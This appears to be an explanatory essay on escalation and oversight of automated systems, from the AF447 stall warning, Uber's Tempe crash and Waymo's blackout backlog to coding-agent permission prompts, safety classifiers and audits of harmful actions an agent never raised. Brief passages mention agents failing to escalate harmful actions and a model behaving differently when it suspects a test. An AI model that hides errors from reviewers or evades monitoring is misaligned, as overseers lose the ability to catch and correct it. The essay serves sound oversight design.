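On flight AF 447, the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* explains that the plane's systems disregard the angle of attack, which the warning depends on, whenever the measured speed is below 60 knots. This makes sense when the plane is rolling along the ground, where the reading means little. In the air, it meant that the warning was silent in a deep stall, as it would be in normal flight.

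When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have taken the warning as a reason to stop lowering the nose, but the flight recordings can't show whether the copilot did.

The silence also affected the captain, the most senior pilot, whom the copilots began calling for help at 2:10:50. The captain returned about 50 seconds later but heard very little of the warning, because it stopped within seconds of the captain's return.

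The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, so a warning that kept sounding might not have saved the plane. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warnings were false or mistook the plane's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. But when the warning stopped, the crew lost important evidence while they still had more than two and a half minutes left. Flying magazine reported that the BEA's recommendations included a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

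Medical software can have the same ambiguity. Epic's sepsis model sometimes has no usable score for a patient, and a nurse who sees no alert can't tell whether the score is low or missing. A separate signal for missing scores would remove the ambiguity but give staff one more alert to deal with.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the operator got almost no warning.

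The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second at this point while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The software didn't alert the operator when this "action suppression" began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the software still couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In this case, the delay ended about 0.2 seconds before impact.

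A false alert is much less harmful than a false emergency stop, so it makes sense for a car to alert the operator on weaker evidence than it needs to brake. Uber's design delayed both. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people to react. There was a better opportunity in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the changing classifications could have shown that the software hadn't reliably identified what was ahead, but the design didn't use them to trigger an alert. It is unknown how many needless alerts such a trigger would have produced.

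The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At about 44 miles per hour, a car travels roughly 350 feet in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have stopped in about 190 feet.

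The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It faulted Uber for doing too little to counter this complacency. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded them.

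Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked independently of Uber's software, whenever that software was driving. After the crash, Uber made both available again, put a second operator back in the car, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Calling a driver back

A conditionally automated car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a highway in good weather. The driver may look away from the road but must take control when the car issues a takeover request. This request is self-triggered escalation with a deadline, because the car has to detect that it will need help several seconds in advance.

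A driver who has been reading has to look up, take the wheel, work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, and then choose what to do. Taking the wheel is quick, but understanding the situation takes longer. In the simulator study *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. The drivers given five seconds acted sooner, but they generally handled the takeover worse and checked their surroundings less. Measuring only how fast drivers respond can therefore make a short warning look better than it is.

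People take longer to respond when there is no emergency. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton let drivers resume control at their own pace and recorded times from about 2 seconds to more than 25. With a range that wide, a deadline that suits the average driver will be too short for many others. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself.

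Cars can't always give drivers ten seconds' notice. The long-range radar on Uber's test car could detect objects up to 591 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about nine seconds at 45 miles per hour and under six seconds at 70.

Uber's system gave the best warnings for the most predictable handovers. It sounded an early alert when the car was about to leave the mapped area, and another if the operator didn't respond. But if a sensor failed, the alert came only as the system disengaged. Any escalation with a deadline has the same problem. The operator has the least time to prepare for the cases the software can't predict, which are probably also the ones it handles worst.

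In a safer design, the car slows down or pulls over by itself if nobody responds to the alert, so the driver's help is useful but not required. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop.

### Why most alarms are false

Uber was worried about false alarms for good reason, because when danger is rare, even an accurate alarm is usually wrong. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. An alarm detects 95% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and also goes off in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases:

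| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The safe cases outnumber the dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so the false-alarm rate affects the result far more than the sensitivity does.

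| Change to the alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Raise sensitivity from 95% to 100% | 2.0% |
| Cut false alarms from 5% to 1% | 8.7% |
| Cut false alarms from 5% to 0.1% | 48.7% |

An alarm that is nearly always false can still be worth answering. In the original example, a person has to check about 54 alarms to find one dangerous case. If each check costs $1, checking is worthwhile whenever catching a dangerous case saves more than $54. This calculation assumes that the person checks every alarm with equal care, even after many false ones.

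Only one in about 19,000 cases that raise no alert is dangerous. Someone who works with this alarm for a month will learn, correctly, that its alerts are usually false and that a case without an alert is almost always safe. Both lessons make that person less likely to catch the next dangerous case.

### Compliance and reliance

In a 2001 paper on how people respond to warnings, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer called these two kinds of trust compliance, which means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it doesn't. The Tempe operator relied on a silent system, while the Air France crew didn't comply with a warning that was sounding.

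In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while watching for equipment failures, some with an alarm prone to false alarms and others with one prone to misses. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as one might expect, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more. This is probably because a false alarm is obvious to the person who checks it and makes the whole system seem unreliable.

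Other experiments suggest that people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. In a 1995 study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants did this with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Someone who treated the 1.9% alarm the same way would respond to about 2 of the 95 real alarms. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment's range, and people may behave differently when lives are at stake. But it shows how an alarm with 95% sensitivity could prevent almost nothing.

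A less sensitive alarm can therefore stop more dangerous cases, even though it misses more of them. In the table, which uses invented response rates, it misses four times as many as the more sensitive alarm.

| Out of 100,000 cases | Sensitive alarm | Stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases that set it off | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 13.8% |
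| Share of real alarms that people act on | 50% | 80% |
| Dangerous cases that people stop | About 48 | 64 |

The stricter alarm does better here only because people act on a larger share of its real alarms. If they acted on only half, as they do with the other alarm, they would stop 40 dangerous cases instead of 48. A designer who wants to make an alarm stricter should therefore measure how people respond to it as well as its accuracy.

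People who come to trust the alarm when it sounds may also trust it more when it is silent, even though the stricter alarm misses 20 dangerous cases instead of 5. They may then stop keeping watch themselves and miss any of those cases they would otherwise have caught.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent's permission prompts work like an alarm that goes off for nearly everything. People scrutinize the prompts less as they answer more of them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic tried to measure directly how well people check such prompts in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

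A research company changed only the text of the permission prompt, so the dangerous command it showed never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, which gives the full set of results.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
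|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of those 116 commands (about 5%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

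The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who reached 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous one may have been clicking quickly from the start. Unless the research company randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

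The test setting also differed from ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have found it harder to recognize danger in an unfamiliar project, where they couldn't know which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often professional programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably do better than those programmers on commands as plainly dangerous as these.

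The experiment didn't measure how often reviewers refused harmless commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. This is less of a concern for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's separate test on ordinary use. The study doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers would have refused if they had been as strict as the classifier.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes before the work starts and covers choices the user probably has an opinion about, such as which approach to take, whereas a permission request may be for one technical command among dozens.

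The 39% doesn't measure how often people detect bad plans, because many rejections may simply express a preference for another approach. Most permission requests are also safe, so a low rejection rate for those is partly correct. Still, the contrast suggests that people will disagree with an agent when the question is worth their attention, and asking fewer, larger questions would make better use of that attention. A plan can still leave out the dangerous detail. For example, someone could approve a plan to "delete old branches" without learning that the agent would delete them from the shared server.

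Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or told it not to ask again about a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The share of users with a standing rule to allow some shell commands was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. A person who turns the prompts off can't refuse even an obviously dangerous command. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning the prompts off.

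### Waymo's blackout backlog

Approval fatigue builds up as one person answers many requests. Requests can also arrive faster than a whole team can answer them, as happened to the driverless taxi company Waymo during a power failure in San Francisco.

Waymo employs remote staff to help its cars with difficult situations. A car sends them a specific question and can use or reject their answer. They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

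Waymo has one person answering requests for every 43 cars, which works only if the cars seldom request help at the same time. Waymo doesn't publish how long an average answer takes, but if it took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle at most 140 requests a minute, or one per car every 21 minutes.

Waits grow sharply as staff get busier. Consider one person who takes 30 seconds on average to answer a request. If the requests come at random and the answers vary in length in a standard way, queueing theory gives:

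average wait = 30 seconds × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the person is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Sharing requests among many people keeps waits short until the team nears its limit. Past that limit, the queue grows until requests slow down.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level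 and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the request backlog. The cars got through most intersections without trouble, and Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

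The delays affected emergency services. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

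Each car's query may have been reasonable on its own, but all the cars became uncertain at the same time for the same reason, so a team large enough for an ordinary day was too small. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was more an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

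The order in which staff answer requests can also matter. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Answering the car at the back first doesn't help if the car in front can't move. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would, though this was speculation about the industry and not a finding about Waymo.

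The safety of a request for help also depends on what the system does while it waits. A coding agent that waits for permission usually harms nobody, but a car that waits in an intersection can block an ambulance. Smith argues that the industry should perhaps classify a car as conditionally automated, rather than highly automated, if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. By that standard, Waymo's remote staff were doing part of the job that a conditionally automated car leaves to its driver.

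### Making the cars ask less

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. Waymo told the city that it had also created a system for prioritizing problems. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its larger fleet, so that cars cross dark intersections "more decisively".

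Some of this reduces needless requests without making the cars less careful. A car that knows the power is out has better evidence about what a dark traffic light means, so it is more likely to be right. But acting more decisively may also mean that a car has to be less confident before it asks for help. Someone counting requests would not be able to tell the two changes apart, and only the second increases the risk of a missed escalation.

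A lower escalation threshold can be right during a blackout because a backlog of questions makes each new one more harmful. Suppose a wrong decision at an intersection normally does 1,000 times as much harm as a question, so a car should ask when it is less than 99.9% sure. If the backlog makes each question ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 99%. A car that is 99.5% sure should ask on an ordinary day but not during the blackout. The car can't calculate this threshold alone, because the harm from its question includes the extra wait for every car behind it in the queue. Someone has to give it the queue length or set a different threshold for the whole fleet.

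The danger is that nobody notices the new mistakes. A backlog blocks streets, attracts cameras and leads to public hearings, but a car that crosses a dark intersection without asking and narrowly misses a cyclist it misjudged may leave no record that anyone reviews.

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses shows what can happen when a car wrongly decides to move. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars stopped for a school bus, determined that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

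Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behavior and recalled the software on 3,067 cars, although no collisions had occurred. The incidents happened before the blackout, so Waymo's changes to the confirmation requests didn't cause them. They show that a car can be confident while applying a courtesy rule in the wrong situation, so nothing prompts it to ask for help.

A car may also fail to recognize the situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, in some cases because they hadn't recognized the zone. Making a car quicker to ask a person when it is unsure wouldn't help if it misses the zone with confidence.

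### When the person gives the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car sent a request for help with a school bus and received the wrong answer. Waymo had begun fixing the software two months earlier. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings.

A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and stopped first. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

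The car had behaved correctly until it asked the assistant. The assistant's answer led to a worse outcome than if the car had stayed where it was without asking. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No".

Companies often describe the car's ability to reject bad advice as the safeguard against such errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a 2026 inquiry into seven self-driving car companies, notes that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt is reasonable because a car requests help when its own system is uncertain. If the system cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active, it is poorly placed to detect that the answer is wrong.

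Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection contributed. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local license. Distance seems an unlikely explanation in this case, because the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its US centers at 150 milliseconds.

A wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. Waymo could therefore let one person tell a car to stay put but require a second person to agree before it passes what might be a school bus. This would use more staff time on each request, and staff time ran out during the blackout.

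It is unclear how far Waymo has solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators opened an inquiry in November into whether the software update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. Some may have happened because a person answered the car's request for help incorrectly, and others because the car never sent a request. These failures would need different fixes.

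All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request remote help. That figure would show how close the remote staff are to being overwhelmed and whether a software update had reduced the number of requests, but not how often a car should have requested help and didn't.

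## Finding the cases the model never raised

An escalation record can look excellent even when most errors were never escalated. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 cases of possible fraud and got 21 wrong. The paper then tested a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent requested review or if its conclusion contradicted a clearly high or low score from a separate fraud model. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. A reviewer who saw only those two would think the rule worked perfectly, but it would have missed the other 19 errors.

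The researchers could count those 19 errors because they knew the right answer to all 60 cases. Most organizations learn the outcome mainly for the cases that somebody reviews.

### What an escalation log leaves out

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The agent raises 200 of these actions with a reviewer, who judges them all correctly.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
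|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not raised | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |

The agent's catch rate, the share of harmful actions it raised, is 60% (60 of 100). But the log contains only the actions the agent raised, so it shows 60 catches and no misses. The log would be the same if the agent had missed no harmful actions or 400 of them.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a general version of this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study filters that choose which items people review, such as a search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Reviewers would find the same things among the selected items even if every omitted item were relevant, so no analysis of the selected items can rule that out. Reviewing the 200 raised actions more carefully doesn't help, so somebody has to check some of the other 9,800.

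### Verification bias

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn which patients with normal scans are ill. A study that counts only patients who had biopsies will overstate the share of disease the scan detects. This error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction for it.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented group of 500 patients.

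| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated number with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The corrected estimate is about 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. This assumption would often fail for a coding agent. Suppose users check 490 of the unraised actions because something about them looks odd, and find 10 harmful ones. The correction would estimate 10/490 × 9,800 = 200 misses, five times the true number. Later methods can allow for other reasons for checking, but only if someone recorded them.

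The correction also becomes unreliable when checks find very few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, if checks had found one diseased patient among those with normal scans, rather than two, the estimated catch rate would have risen from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. Finding one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

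### Selective labels

Bail decisions hide outcomes in a different way, because a court can learn whether a defendant would return for the next hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues examine how to evaluate algorithms on such records in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The records are especially misleading when judges act on information that the data omit, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

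One solution is to compare judges. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges get similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases show what happens to some of the people strict judges would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this requires random assignment and judges who differ in how they decide.

A firm could do the same with escalation thresholds. Suppose it randomly assigns its agent's sessions to the usual threshold, which raises 200 actions in 10,000, or to a higher one, which raises 600. If reviewers find 60 harmful actions per 10,000 at the usual threshold and 85 at the higher one, the usual threshold misses about 25 that the higher one catches. If there are another 15 that neither threshold raises, the firm can't detect them from this comparison.

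Cases like those 15 are a problem for most statistical corrections. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the standard methods need every kind of case to have some chance of being checked. They propose assuming that experts are right wherever they consistently make the same decision. This may be reasonable for experienced professionals. For an agent, it would mean treating consistent silence as evidence of safety, which is what is in doubt.

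*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results when decision-makers use unrecorded information. To get a single estimate, it must assume that the records explain which cases were selected and that every kind of case could have been selected. A random audit meets both conditions because selection doesn't depend on anything about the case, and each case has a known chance of being selected.

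### How many cases to audit

If the firm reviews a random 5% of the 9,800 unraised actions, it will check 490 and should find about two of the 40 misses. Each miss it finds represents 20 in the full set, so the estimate depends heavily on luck.

| Harmful actions found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 20 | 75% |
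| 2 | 28% | 40 | 60% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 60 or more | 50% or less |

About one audit in eight would find nothing. A clean audit limits how many misses there could plausibly be, but it doesn't rule them out. If *r* is the share of unraised actions that are harmful, the chance of drawing 490 harmless ones is (1 − *r*)^490. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.6%, so the firm can be 95% confident that there are no more than about 60 misses. The upper limit on *r* is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews.

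Even a clean audit is consistent with up to 60 misses, so with 60 known catches it shows only that the agent caught at least half of the harmful actions. If the audit found two misses, the upper limit on total misses would be about 120.

A tighter limit takes many more reviews. The figures below come from a formula by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, applied to the same 9,800 actions, again with 95% confidence.

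| To rule out this many misses or more | Reviews needed if all are clean | Share of unraised actions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 480 | 5% |
| 20 | 1,360 | 14% |
| 10 | 2,540 | 26% |
| 5 | 4,420 | 45% |

They also prove that no other method of choosing cases can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are. A firm can spread the reviews over several months if the agent and its work stay the same. But once the firm uses the audit's findings to improve the agent or the trigger, it needs a new sample to measure the improved version.

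Lawyers have long used such samples to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin can be useless when harm is rare. For the coding agent, 2% of the unraised actions would be 196, nearly twice the total number of harmful ones.

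These calculations also assume that reviewers recognize every harmful action. If they recognized only half, the upper limit on misses after a clean audit would double from 60 to about 120. If they recognized only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the limit would be about 440.

Knowing that the agent saw no problem may also influence reviewers. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the possible error has no limit if the people checking a sample know or can guess the earlier decision. A firm can reduce this risk by mixing raised and unraised actions and hiding which are which.

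### Checking high-stakes actions more often

A firm can find more misses with the same 490 reviews by concentrating on actions that could do serious harm. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unraised actions are high-stakes, such as deletions and payments, and these 800 include 30 of the 40 misses.

| | Random 5% | Weighted toward high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions reviewed | 40 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
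| Other actions reviewed | 450 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Expected high-stakes misses found | 1.5 | 15 |
| Expected other misses found | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Most high-stakes misses possible if the audit is clean | About 70 | 5 |
| Most other misses possible if the audit is clean | About 70 | About 360 |

The weighted audit finds far more of the serious misses, and finding none is much stronger evidence that few exist. But the firm learns very little about the other 9,000 actions.

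To estimate the total number of misses, the firm has to correct for the weighting by dividing the finds in each group by the share of that group it reviewed. Fifteen high-stakes finds at a 50% audit rate represent 30 misses, while a single find among the other actions, at a 1% rate, represents 100. Without this correction, the firm would take the 3% find rate from 15 finds in 490 reviews and wrongly estimate 300 misses among the 9,800.

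That last figure makes the estimated total unstable, typically off by about 32 misses, compared with 28 for the plain random sample. A milder weighting, with about 165 reviews of high-stakes actions and 325 of the rest, would reduce the typical error to about 20. The best weighting therefore depends on whether the firm wants to estimate the total number of misses or find the worst ones.

Software should sort the actions by type, using its own record of what the agent did. If the agent rated the stakes itself and deleted a shared folder that it mistook for a temporary one, it would also put that deletion in the group that people rarely check.

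A small first audit can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a check of 350 LinkedIn records that a Qwen model had labelled. The model had missed 62 records it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 8. The paper estimates that the misses caused 91% of the resulting bias, so further checks would be most useful among the unflagged records.

In US laboratories that examine cervical smears, a second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases first judged negative before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from higher-risk patients.

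### Other evidence of misses

Random audits are expensive when harm is rare, so organizations also use other evidence. Each source overlooks some kinds of miss.

| Evidence | Misses it overlooks |
|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, and misses that occur only when the model doesn't suspect a test |
| Later outcomes | Near misses, slow harms, and harms that nobody traces back to the action |
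| Complaints and incident reports | Harms that people don't notice, don't know how to report or have no reason to report |
| A second model's review of past records | Mistakes that both models make, and harms that the records don't show |

**Planted cases** measure the catch rate directly, because the tester knows how many there are. If the agent raises 60 of 100 planted cases and also raises 60 real ones, the estimate is 60/0.6 = 100 real harmful actions, of which it missed 40. This works only if planted cases are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier to notice and the agent raises 90 of them, the same calculation gives about 60/0.9 = 67 harmful actions and only 7 misses.

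Anthropic similarly warns that Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the classifier's 7% miss rate on those attacks doesn't measure its miss rate in ordinary use.

Later outcomes are useful for finding cases the AI didn't raise when the harm eventually becomes visible regardless of the AI's judgment, as with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. They are less useful when a coding agent exposes a password, because an attacker may not use it for months, if ever.

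**Complaints** can make a detection system look much better than it is if they are the only way its misses are found. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that Facebook's systems found over 97% of the hate speech the company removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Rosen, then the company's head of integrity, notes that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The coding agent could score about 97% on the same measure while raising only 60 of its 100 harmful actions. If users complained about only two of the 40 it missed, there would be 62 known harmful actions, and the agent would have raised 60 of them.

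Facebook emphasizes prevalence, the share of content views that include prohibited material. It estimated that hate speech accounted for about 5 in every 10,000 views. The estimate comes from a sample of views labelled by people, so it includes posts that neither the software nor users had reported, as long as the labellers recognize them as hate speech.

A second model can reread far more records than people can. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used one to check 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. It disagreed with 5,289 of the reports. Another radiologist reviewed those disagreements in under five hours and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the original reports had missed. The 47 are a minimum, because nobody rechecked the X-rays on which the AI and the report agreed. In this study the AI was checking people,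 but the method also works for checking an AI.

The second model needs its own test. *APort Vault* (2026) used payment records to establish which unauthorized transfers AI agents had made, then checked whether two other models could identify them. Grok 4.6 found 99.1%, but Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4% and missed 3,356 transfers. Without the payment records, a firm using Mistral would have had no way to know that the model had missed more than a third of them.

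A failed check shouldn't count as evidence of safety. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system excludes inconclusive and failed reviews from the examples that teach its screening model what safe behavior looks like, and it treats its rate of confirmed defects as a lower bound on the true rate.

### Published audits

It is unclear how many organizations audit the cases their AI didn't raise, since they don't have to publish the results. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians in the PRAIM study and the first phase of Utah's pilot also checked cases the AI hadn't raised.

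Smaller audits provide much weaker evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that find studies of human-AI collaboration and extract their results. A separate agent rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each of three steps. It agreed with 90% of the decisions in the first screening and 83% after full-text review, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, which they call a "sanity check" rather than a formal study.

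Anthropic used its sample of ordinary coding-agent actions only to measure how often its classifier blocked actions needlessly. The published miss rates come from artificial attacks and from oversteps that someone had already noticed. Human review of a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed would give a better idea of what it misses in ordinary use.

### What a falling escalation rate means

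Suppose the coding agent raised 200 of its 10,000 actions for review last month and 120 this month. The agent may have become better at choosing when to ask, its work may have become easier, or it may be missing more cases it should have raised.

| | Last month | Better judgement | Easier work | More misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions raised | 200 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmful actions raised | 60 | 80 | 36 | 36 |
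| Harmful actions missed | 40 | 20 | 24 | 64 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% | 60% | 36% |

The log would be identical in the last two columns. In both, the agent raised 120 actions and 36 were harmful.

A 5% random audit might also fail to show whether the work had become easier or the agent was missing more. On average, it would find about one miss in the first situation and about three in the second, and finding exactly two would be almost equally likely in both. Planting 200 cases would give a clearer answer. The agent would raise about 120 of them if the work had become easier and 72 if it was missing more, assuming the planted cases were as hard to notice as real ones.

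The firm could also give the agent the same test tasks every month. If the agent escalates less often in real work but just as often on the test tasks, the work has probably changed. If it escalates less often on both, the agent has probably changed, and the firm can compare its responses with the known answers to see whether it has improved or got worse. A change in the sandbox or the escalation threshold can also lower the escalation rate, so the firm should record when those settings change.

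*READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to compare escalation thresholds without rerunning the agent for each one. The agent first completes a set of test cases without escalating any of them, and the researchers save the results. They can then calculate which errors each threshold would have sent to a person and which it would have let through. The reviewers' accuracy may also change with the threshold, because a more selective agent may send them harder cases, so reviewers who make more mistakes after the escalation rate falls haven't necessarily become careless.

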